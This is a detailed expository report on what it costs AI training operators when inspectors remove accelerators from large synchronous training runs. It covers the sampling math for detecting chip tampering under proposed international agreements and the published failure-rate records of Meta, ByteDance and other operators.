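# What it costs to remove accelerators from a large synchronous training run for inspection

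## Why removing one machine can stop a whole training run

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A cluster may hold 100,000 of them, often eight to a server, and one training run can occupy it for months. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would let inspectors examine a random sample of these chips to check whether the owner has tampered with them. Suppose an inspector asks the operator of such a cluster to remove one eight-chip server halfway through a run. The server holds only 0.008% of the cluster's accelerators, but the usual way of training makes them so dependent on one another that the other 99,992 stop too. The operator's loss depends much more on what happens to those accelerators than on the fraction removed.

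No operator seems to have published a measurement of how much an inspection disrupts a training run. Anyone who wants a figure has to calculate it from records of hardware failures, which interrupt training in much the same way.

### One step of synchronous training

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, compare the output with the right answer, and work backwards to compute the gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters. They then adjust the parameters and start on the next batch. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers spread each full copy over a group of chips called a replica. To process the data faster, they run many replicas in parallel, each on its own share of the batch, and combine the gradients at the end of every step so that all copies of the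 model stay identical.

Replicas differ greatly in size. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on tracing faults in large training jobs, lists Meta's Llama 3 405B as running on 16,384 GPUs in 128 replicas, or 128 GPUs per replica. A later Meta experiment, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), used about 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas of 8,192, and each step took about 20 seconds.

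In a run with four servers, A and B might hold the first and second halves of one copy of a model, while C and D hold the two halves of another. A runs its data through the first half and passes the result to B, which finishes the forward pass, begins the backward pass and sends gradients back to A. C and D do the same with different data. A and C then average their gradients for the first half of the model, B and D average theirs for the second half, and all four update their parameters. If a fault in D adds ten seconds to its share of the work, the step takes ten seconds longer on all four servers. If someone removes D, all training stops, because C has nowhere to send its result, B waits for D's gradients, and A waits for C's.

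This is synchronous training. At any size, a step goes no faster than its slowest participant, as Wang puts it, and stops if any required participant stops. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a 504-GPU run by its operators, describes how they repeatedly excluded servers that still worked but had slowed down, because a single slow server can delay the entire run.

The remaining machines cannot simply continue without the missing one. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the software connecting the chips typically needs a full list of members when it starts, so after a change of membership every machine has to return to a saved state and rebuild its connections.

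### What operators do when a server leaves

Machines in large clusters break often enough that operators have standard remedies, and all of them apply to an inspection too.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of training. When a server leaves, only the work done since the last save is lost. A restart reassembles the job on working machines and loads the checkpoint into all of them. A hot spare (some papers say "warm standby") is a working machine that the operator keeps ready to replace the missing server, so that the restart doesn't have to wait for that server to come back. Elastic training lets the job continue on the remaining machines and adds the missing ones back when they return.

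*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case at the Chinese technology company that closely resembles an inspection. When a training job hung, the company's software evicted six suspect machines, replaced them with hot spares and restarted training without waiting for a diagnosis. Engineers then stress-tested the evicted machines in the background for several days and found that two had defective computing cores.

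The four-server example shows how much the choice of remedy matters. For illustration, assume that D is away for six hours and that a restart takes ten minutes.

| Arrangement | While D is away | Server-hours of training lost |
|---|---|---|
| No spare, no elastic training | A, B and C wait for D | 24, plus a restart |
| One hot spare, E | All training stops for ten minutes, then E does D's work | About 0.7 |
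| Elastic training, no spare | A and B continue; C lacks the other half of its model | 12, plus short stalls |

Elastic training loses 12 server-hours rather than six because C is useless without D. In the simplest designs, removing one server takes its whole replica out of the run. In Meta's experiment, removing one eight-GPU server would therefore take out 8,192 GPUs, or 1,024 servers, until the operator rebuilt the replica with a replacement. The other 11 replicas would keep training.

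Some elastic training is already in production. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemini 2.5, which describes training that continues automatically on fewer chips after a local failure. More radical designs don't require all chips to train in lockstep. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), groups of chips in Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo train independently, and the system combines their updates once a quorum of groups has reported. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that losing chips still reduces the amount of data in each step, and that a group that returns has out-of-date parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the work in April and described resilient training as something it was still exploring.

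### Standstill, missing capacity and idle spares

An inspection can cost an operator in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they grow with different things.

Standstill is time in which the whole run makes no progress, and the accelerator time it wastes grows with the size of the cluster. One minute of standstill on 100,000 accelerators wastes about 1,667 accelerator-hours, as much as an eight-accelerator server provides in almost nine days. For a cluster of that size, cutting a few minutes from the restart therefore saves more accelerator time than returning the inspected server a week earlier.

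Missing capacity is the work that absent machines would have done while the rest of the run continues. If only the inspected server is missing, the run loses eight accelerator-hours per hour, which is negligible. If removing the server also takes out a replica of 8,192 accelerators, each hour of absence loses as much work as stopping the whole run for five minutes.

Idle spares are machines that the operator has bought and powers but does not train on. The operator bears their cost for the whole training run, even if no inspection takes place. Part of that cost may be recoverable. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, points out that spares can run low-priority work until the main job needs them. Operators also keep some spares for ordinary breakdowns, so only the additional ones count as a cost of inspection.

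In a planned removal, the operator takes out a healthy machine at a chosen moment after a checkpoint. The run still has to stop and restart, but it should lose less time than it would in a failure. Epoch AI divides the time lost to failures into saving checkpoints, redoing the work done since the last one, and recovery. An operator who saves a checkpoint just before removing the machine has no work to redo. The operator also doesn't have to search for a faulty machine, which took engineers more than half an hour on average by hand in a study Wang cites, because the inspector tells the operator which machine to remove.

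*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at short notice and at random times, so that a cheater cannot cover anything up. Operators could still save a checkpoint first, because that also requires only short notice. Meta's experimental system wrote its state to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. Operators also have practice in setting healthy machines aside. While Llama 3.1 405B was training, Meta updated drivers and other software a few servers at a time, roughly once a day according to Epoch AI.

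### Why inspect the chips physically

Remote checks would spare the operator all of this. A chip could keep a signed record of the computations it has run and send it to the verifier without anyone touching the server. But the party under suspicion owns the chip and can tamper with it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a common attack. The chip is supposed to run firmware, its built-in control software, only if the firmware has a valid cryptographic signature. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip then runs software that can misreport what the chip does. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes, as hardware security specialists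 generally do, that unlimited physical access defeats such safeguards.

The same paper argues for inspection because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that the attacker could hardly hide from someone who examines it later, especially if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "tamper-evident" for measures that do not prevent tampering but let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. A tamper-proof chip would be one that no relevant attacker has the means to alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on-chip verification needs random inspections unless the chips are tamper-proof.

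How much an inspection would prove is open to dispute. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, states can probably defeat even the best protective enclosures now available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues add that as chips grow more complex, malicious alterations become harder both to make and to find. Cankaya goes furthest in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He would never trust an advanced chip that the relying country had not made itself, even after inspection, and would instead put simple recording devices on the network cables. His scheme still relies on guards, cameras and random checks of seals and sensors, but it greatly reduces the need to pull accelerators out of a running cluster. The cost of removals therefore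 matters most for agreements that rely on the chips' own safeguards.

### In place, for hours or for days

An inspection in place leaves the server in its rack. The inspector might compare serial numbers, look at seals or review camera footage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using cameras inside data centers to make sure that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips, and considers such cameras standard equipment already. If the inspector only looks at the outside of the server, training can go on. But if the inspection makes any chips pause, even for seconds, the others have to wait. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* raises this worry about its own plan to have chips occasionally pause to record the contents of their memory.

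Inspecting a chip closely requires switching off its server and getting past the cooling equipment, which in effect takes the server out of the run even if it never leaves the data center. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors confirm the chip's serial number, read its logs, and check that nobody has physically tampered with the logging. They could do this at the data center or at a neutral site, to which the operator would send the server after removing its storage. The paper assumes that one inspector could handle at least 1,000 chips a year. Over about 2,000 working hours, that allows up to two hours per chip, or 16 hours for an eight-chip server if one person examines every chip. No one has timed the inspection, but this planning assumption suggests that the server would be out of the run for hours, plus any transport time.

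Other examinations would probably take days. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems, recommends X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards. The most thorough method destroys the chip. A laboratory strips it layer by layer and scans each layer under an electron microscope to compare the circuits with the declared design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest working on several copies of a chip at once, which would be faster but destroy more chips. A server that has lost an accelerator needs a replacement accelerator before it can train again.

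The size of the sealed unit also affects how many accelerators have to be removed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers enclosures around a single chip, a tray of several accelerators or an entire rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design and install, but opening a sealed rack to inspect one accelerator may take 72 out of service. The wiring between accelerators affects how easily the rest can work around a missing one. Spares can cover for it fairly easily in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, but in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, a single dead device makes it harder to route data.

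If an operator has a hot spare, the run stops once, for about as long as the restart takes, whether the inspection takes hours or days. When the server comes back, it can join the pool of spares, which avoids a second stop to reinstall it. Longer inspections tie up a spare for longer, so an operator who runs frequent, long inspections needs a bigger pool. An operator with neither a spare nor elastic training has to keep the whole cluster waiting until the server returns.

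## How many accelerators inspectors would need to examine

If the owner of a cluster has tampered with enough machines, a fairly small random sample will probably include one of them, so inspectors do not need to open every machine. The sample size they need depends mostly on the smallest violation they want to catch. The cost to the operator depends on the sample size and on how many accelerators have to leave the run each time inspectors pick one.

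### The sampling rule

Suppose that an owner has tampered with a share q of its machines, and that examining a tampered machine reveals the tampering with probability r. A machine drawn at random then gives the owner away with probability qr and fails to do so with probability 1 − qr. The chance that n independent draws all fail is 1 − qr multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors who want to find at least one tampered machine with probability p need that chance to be no larger than 1 − p, which gives

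n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr)

Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of finding tampering (p = 95%) when 1% of machines have been tampered with (q = 1%), and an examination never misses it (r = 1). They need to examine 299 machines, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about −2.996 / −0.01005, rounded up. If an examination finds only half of all tampering (r = 0.5), they need 598. If examinations are perfect but the owner has tampered with only one machine in a thousand, they need 2,995. When q is small, 3/(qr) is a close enough estimate for 95% confidence. Raising confidence has a smaller effect on the sample, since going from 95% to 99% in the first example increases it from 299 to 459.

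The size of the cluster hardly affects how many machines inspectors would need to examine. A sample of 299 would be enough for a cluster of 12,500 servers or a million. The rule slightly overestimates the number needed when the sample is a large part of the cluster, because inspectors do not draw the same machine twice.

The value of r needs more caution because the rule treats every examination as a separate chance of success. That is reasonable if inspectors sometimes overlook a damaged seal. But an owner may have found a way of tampering that the inspectors' tools cannot detect, in which case inspectors will miss it in every machine they open. If there is a 50% chance that the tools work, no sample can raise the probability of detection above 50%. Raising it further would require a more thorough examination, which would take longer.

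Honest operators also benefit from accurate examinations. If 1% of untouched machines show marks that look like tampering, 299 examinations will produce about three false alarms, each of which probably leads to a longer examination. *Part II* of the series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists rare false positives among its design goals for this reason. Its proposal would give each accelerator a separate processor that checks how the owner uses it, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering.

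Inspectors can spread the sample over a run. If tampering leaves permanent marks, inspecting 299 servers over 26 weeks, or 11 to 12 a week, gives the same chance of detection by the end as inspecting them all at once. However, an owner who tampers in the first week may go undetected for months. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of detection within every 30-day period need to examine 299 servers a month, or about 1,800 over half a year. The two schedules would cause very different amounts of downtime, which a later section estimates.

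### Servers, racks and where the tampering sits

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight to a server has 12,500 servers. A sample of 299 servers is 2.4% of the cluster and holds 2,392 accelerators. If the same cluster consists of 72-accelerator racks that inspectors can only open whole, it has 1,389 racks. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the racks, or 14, inspectors need to examine about 266 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 14. That is 19% of the cluster, or 19,152 accelerators.

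Both owners have tampered with about 1,000 accelerators. The number of draws is also similar, but each draw now removes nine times as much hardware from the run. If the owner has tampered with every accelerator in the affected racks, inspectors only have to examine one accelerator per rack. The other 18,886 leave the run because they share an enclosure with an examined one.

If the owner has instead scattered 1,000 tampered accelerators at random over the cluster, about half of the racks contain at least one. Five racks are then enough, provided that inspectors examine all 72 accelerators in each.

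| Unit that leaves the run | Tampering fills 1% of units | Same number of tampered accelerators, scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Server of 8 | 299 servers (2,392 accelerators) | 38 servers (304 accelerators) |
| Rack of 72 | About 266 racks (19,152 accelerators) | 5 racks (360 accelerators) |

*Own calculation for 100,000 accelerators, a 95% chance of detection and examinations that never miss.*

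Inspectors have to plan for concentrated tampering, because an owner who knows how they sample will confine it to as few units as possible. An owner hiding a training run has a further reason to concentrate it, since accelerators working on one model need fast connections, and these are fastest inside a rack. The operator can reduce the disruption most by letting inspectors remove one server or tray at a time, which rules out seals around whole racks.

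### Sampling for a hidden training run

The rule does not tell inspectors what share of tampered machines to look for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* derives the share from the size of the training run that an agreement forbids. In the scheme of its author, Yonadav Shavit, the chips' memory snapshots capture part of the model and come at random times, so that the owner cannot swap in harmless data just before. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, and so are signs that someone has tampered with the recording. Inspectors therefore have to draw at least one chip that took part in the run. For this they need to examine s chips in each monitoring period, where

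s ≥ [ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's worked figures |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Operations in the forbidden run | 3.14 × 10²³ and up |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an NVIDIA H100) |
| T | Length of the run in days | Makes little difference for small runs |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
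| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |

This is the basic rule with q and r filled in. H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives q, the share of the owner's chips that took part. The expression with the exponent replaces r and is the probability that a chip records at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip records an average of three in 30 days and has a 95% chance of recording at least one. The last factor, Tₘ/T, spreads the samples over all the monitoring periods that a long run covers.

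The table below gives Shavit's figures for an owner of 100,000 H100s. The last two rows are projections of what larger versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, would require.

| Size of the forbidden run | Operations | H100s that could finish it in a year | Chips to examine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
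| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

To catch a run the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the owner's chips every year, or about 67 a day. For the largest run, five a month would be enough. (The table appears to use an approximation for the largest run. The formula gives 59 a year if the run lasts a year and about 45 if it lasts 30 days.) Since inspectors pick chips at random, almost every chip will be in a different server, so examining 67 chips a day would involve nearly 67 servers.

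Some of the assumptions make the samples larger than they need to be. Shavit assumes the cheater uses every chip at full speed, which no real training run achieves. A real run of the same size would occupy more chips and be easier to find. Other assumptions make inspection look easier than it is. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the forbidden size, because snapshots from the first H operations do not prove a violation. Halving H makes up for this but roughly doubles the sample. The formula also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the owner's chips, since they cannot sample a chip they do not know about.

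An owner might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this barely helps, because inspectors then have more monitoring periods in which to sample one of those chips. Even if the run takes 100 times as long, the probability of detection falls by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

Collusion is harder to deal with, because if several owners each contribute a few chips, each may have used only a tiny share of its own stock. Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as one stock. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 examinations a year, or 2.3% of all chips. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors,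 fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

At full speed, the 100,000 H100s in this reference's main example would complete 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, so a run of several months on them would be much larger than the largest run in the table. If that run broke the agreement, nearly every chip in the cluster would hold evidence of it. Examining one chip would expose the violation with a probability of about 95%, and examining five would be enough even if each examination succeeded only half the time. Inspectors need to remove hundreds or thousands of chips only if they are looking for something much smaller than the main run, such as a secret project on a few racks. If negotiators lower the threshold for a forbidden run by a factor of ten, they therefore raise the number of removals by about the same factor.

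The number of accelerators inspectors need to sample will also rise over time if the goal is to prevent a particular capability. As chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, so inspectors have to sample more chips to find the ones involved. Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples.

### What later proposals say about frequency and cost

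*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that countries declare their data centers and keep a register of the chips in them. Inspectors would then confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. This could be much less disruptive than looking for tampering, since inspectors may be able to check the chips in place. The report also proposes cameras and perimeter controls in case routine visits are too infrequent to catch someone moving chips between visits. It suggests gathering chips in a few facilities, where they would be easier to watch.

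*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes a scheme in which much of the monitoring happens outside the chips, in devices that record network traffic or power use. The devices would sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of them. The passage doesn't give a sample size or an interval. As in Cankaya's scheme, inspectors would have less need to remove accelerators. Removing a power sensor need not interrupt the run, but removing a device that carries data between accelerators probably would.

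The layer-by-layer examination described earlier, which the RAND paper also considers, uses up chips. If a laboratory in a hurry used a separate copy of the chip for each layer, examining a 100-layer chip would use up 100 chips, or 0.1% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster, plus more copies to average out noise in the scans.

How often inspectors need such an examination depends on how they expect a cheater to work. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a capable state could not economically modify thousands of chips one by one, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing more serious because it would spread to a whole production run. With such a backdoor, q in the sampling rule would be close to one, so a few chips would suffice if the examination could find it. Inspectors could even take most of them from new deliveries or the operator's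 spares instead of the running cluster, as long as they also checked that the chips in the cluster were the same. They would need to remove many chips during a run only to look for tampering after delivery.

Ansari classes on-site inspection as deployable by governments now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. His survey of 20 mechanisms gives no inspection frequency and explicitly leaves economic costs aside. His rating of inspection as deployable now also seems to fit ordinary visits better than an extensive program of removals. He cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples, and the framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

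Petrie and Aarne recommend tamper-evident enclosures for situations in which inspectors have access to the accelerators and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. They do not expect every seal to be perfect, but they argue that an owner could hardly break the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without someone noticing. Sampling relies on the same reasoning. They come closest to stating a budget when they offer a rough guess that a burden is significant if it adds 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, or 20% if it has high-level support. These figures cover their whole hardware system and are not based on the cost of inspections.

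Shavit likewise thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%, and warns that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. But *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* lists only three running costs: pauses to save snapshots and checkpoints, storage for training records, and computing time to re-run parts of the training. It omits the training time a cluster loses when inspectors remove chips. Shavit suggests that companies practice inspections with governments and nonprofits, partly to better estimate the cost.

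The most intrusive of these proposals relies least on sampling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow fewer inspections.

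Random sampling alone could hardly enforce limits this low. Neither paper makes the calculation, but by Shavit's formula, inspectors would need about 7,600 examinations a year to catch a run of 10²⁴ operations by an owner of 100,000 H100s. For a run of 10²² operations, they would need about 764,000, or nearly eight per chip. Prior approval and a permanent presence avoid the need for so many examinations. The treaty would also largely remove the problem of inspecting frontier training runs by forbidding them. At full speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Removing chips could still disrupt their other uses and any larger runs that the treaty's technical body allowed as exceptions. That body could also order a pause in an approved run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

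### What current law requires

No law or international agreement in force appears to require an operator to take accelerators out of a cluster for inspection, based on Ansari's April 2026 survey, which covers the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and international proposals. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers and cloud providers to report large training runs and clusters, but another order revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers.

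According to Ansari, all three approaches rely on companies' self-reported computing figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. International proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation. American export controls on AI chips come closest to needing inspections, since they depend on who uses a chip after its sale and where, but Ansari finds that the controls provide no way to verify either.

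## Operators' records of how often large runs are interrupted

Large training runs already stop several times a day because of hardware faults, software bugs and maintenance. Some operators have published counts of these stops, which help show how much an extra stop for an inspection would matter. The counts come from ordinary operation, not controlled experiments, so they show how often runs stopped but only suggest why one cluster had fewer stops than another.

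### Llama 3

The best-known record is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a 405-billion-parameter model. It covers 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or 2,048 servers. The run stopped 466 times, an average of once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, a measure Meta calls effective training time. Software handled nearly all the stops, and only three required significant manual intervention.

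Meta attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected stops to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, 54 to software bugs, 35 to network switches and cables, and 32 to unplanned maintenance on individual servers. It suspected or confirmed a hardware problem in about 78% of these stops. Two of the percentages in Meta's paper don't match its counts. Meta reports that faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of the stops and GPU problems of all kinds caused 58.7%, but the counts give 35.3% and 64%.

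Stopping a run of this size also affects the power supply, which a count of lost accelerator-hours doesn't include. When tens of thousands of GPUs go idle or start up together, the data center's demand can fall or jump by tens of megawatts at once. Meta says these swings stretch the limits of the grid.

### Planned stops as a precedent for inspections

The 47 planned stops, nearly one a day, are the closest precedent for an inspection, because Meta interrupted a working run on purpose. Some were for automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and others were for operators to change the configuration or the dataset. Meta doesn't break the 47 down any further, so readers can't tell how often a server had to leave the run. A firmware upgrade may take a server out for a while, but changing the dataset requires only a restart.

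The paper also reports that automated maintenance caused at least one interruption a day, slightly more than 47 in 54 days. Adding the 32 interruptions for unplanned server maintenance, which Meta counted as unexpected, brings the total to 79, or about 1.5 a day.

According to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions, operators often stop healthy runs because new training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches, and firmware and driver updates. The paper classes an interruption as planned if the training system receives notice of it, so even an inspection at short notice would count as planned.

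Meta (2024) described its system of "maintenance trains" in an engineering post that the Llama 3 paper cites. Meta takes a small group of servers out of service, applies every upgrade that is due, returns the servers and moves on to the next group until it has covered the whole cluster. All the other groups stay in service. At the time, Meta had more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and three kinds of server health check. Low-level software often took hours to install or required a reboot, so healthy servers were out of service for about as long as the shorter inspections would take.

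The post shows that Meta routinely took healthy servers out of service, but not how many it removed from the Llama 3 run. It covers all of Meta's clusters, including those that run many small jobs, and large AI jobs could avoid some of these interruptions by arrangement.

Meta also had to choose how many servers to take out at a time. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions but require more reserve capacity. Inspectors face the same choice. Examining 299 servers over 26 weeks takes 299 stops if the servers are removed one at a time. Removing 11 or 12 together each week takes 26 stops but needs up to 12 spare servers at once. The servers can still be a random sample, and the operator need not learn which ones they are until the day they are removed.

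Inspectors could avoid interrupting the run themselves by waiting until the operator has taken a group of servers out for maintenance and then choosing some of them at random. But the operator decides when each server is taken out and could restore tampered servers to their original state beforehand, so inspectors would still need to make some surprise visits.

ByteDance's engineers also stopped runs deliberately to change code or data, without removing machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* covers two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 servers. Engineers restarted training for these changes 20 times in the first run, which lasted three months, and 31 times in a single month in the second.

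Planned stops can also limit lost work. *From Detection to Recovery* documents a 504-GPU run in which operators lost three to six minutes of progress when they stopped training shortly after a checkpoint, while unexpected failures late in the interval between checkpoints lost two to three hours.

On newer rack-scale systems, some operators set capacity aside for maintenance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used 16 of the 18 servers in each 72-GPU rack. The other two ran lower-priority jobs until the main run needed them, so a rack could stay in the run when a server failed or was due for maintenance. An inspector could presumably also take one or two servers from such a rack while the rack stayed in the run, unless a seal around the whole rack prevented it.

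### Later records on a common scale

A run on twice as many servers should stop about twice as often, so a fair comparison between runs requires a rate per server. Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected stops on 2,048 servers in 54 days, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. The rate for planned stops was 0.4.

A later Meta run used about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3's, but stopped only slightly more often. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which for about 4,000 servers works out to roughly nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. They report an effective training time of 95–97%.

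The paper lists the causes of 678 interruptions, which would take about ten weeks to accumulate at that rate. GPU memory caused 155 of them. Devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections caused 122, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. Faulty GPU computation, previously the top cause, had fallen to 50 interruptions, or 7.4%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the decline to work on specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

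Server maintenance caused 42 interruptions, roughly four a week, which is about the same rate as unplanned maintenance in the Llama 3 run. The paper lists these under unexpected interruptions and does not describe the work involved. The list has no separate entry for planned stops, so it doesn't show whether Meta still planned nearly one a day.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found that failure rates differed widely between two clusters at Meta. It analyzed 11 months of data from the clusters, which had about 16,000 and 8,000 A100 GPUs and on which researchers ran four million jobs of all sizes. The rates are based on jobs that used more than 128 GPUs, and a failure was counted if a server dropped out or a job crashed at about the same time as a serious hardware alarm. The larger cluster had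 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the smaller one 2.34, although both had the same basic design. Meta also replaced GPUs in the larger cluster about three times as often, and Kokolis and colleagues think that cluster's workload may have been harder on them.

In the larger cluster, the 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. A driver bug caused one rise, and bad network links on a few servers caused another. Some increases appeared only because Meta had added new health checks, which recorded faults it had probably missed before. An operator that monitors its machines closely can therefore report a higher failure rate than one that monitors the same hardware less closely.

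Kokolis and colleagues observed that the time between failures shrank in proportion to the size of the job, for jobs of up to 4,096 GPUs. They then extended the pattern to sizes they had not observed:

time between failures = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

With the larger cluster's failure rate, the formula predicts an unexpected stop every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for 131,072. Meta's production runs provide a rough check. Llama 3 trained on 16,384 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly every 3.1 hours. For the 32,000-GPU run, the formula predicts a stop every 55 minutes, but the actual interval was 2.6 hours. The production runs used newer GPUs for a single large job, so the comparison doesn't refute the formula, but it shows that a failure rate from one cluster can be badly wrong for another.

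*TrainMover* and *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both cite another figure from this study, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024 GPUs. But at 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a job of that size should fail only once every 29 hours, and Kokolis and colleagues put the interval for jobs four times as large at about 10 hours. The 7.9-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for estimates about larger clusters.

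Records for newer hardware are smaller or less complete. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* used NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. Its operators recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8. The operators also counted 23 abnormal ends to training sessions in 1,294 hours of training, or 7.1 per 1,000 servers per day. The 17 events came from hardware monitoring, while the 23 came from the training software, which also records stops that no hardware fault explains.

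ByteDance's two runs, both on H100-generation GPUs, had 155 and 94 incidents, not counting manual restarts. That is about 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 servers per day. These rates are probably underestimates, because the source table omits failures that ByteDance resolved just by retrying.

| Record | Servers | Period | What the operator counted | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
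| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2,048 | 54 days | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 4,000 | About 10 weeks (inferred) | Interruptions | 2.3 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | About 2,000 | 11 months | Failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | About 1,000 | 11 months | Failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 2.3 |
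| *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, first run | 1,200 | 3 months | Incidents without manual restarts | At least 1.4 |
| *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, second run | 1,200 | 1 month | Incidents without manual restarts | At least 2.6 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 63 | 55 days | Failure events | 4.9 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 60 | 1,294 hours | Abnormal ends to training sessions | 7.1 |

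*Own calculation from published counts, with eight accelerators per server. The rates from Salpekar and colleagues and from Kokolis and colleagues are their own.*

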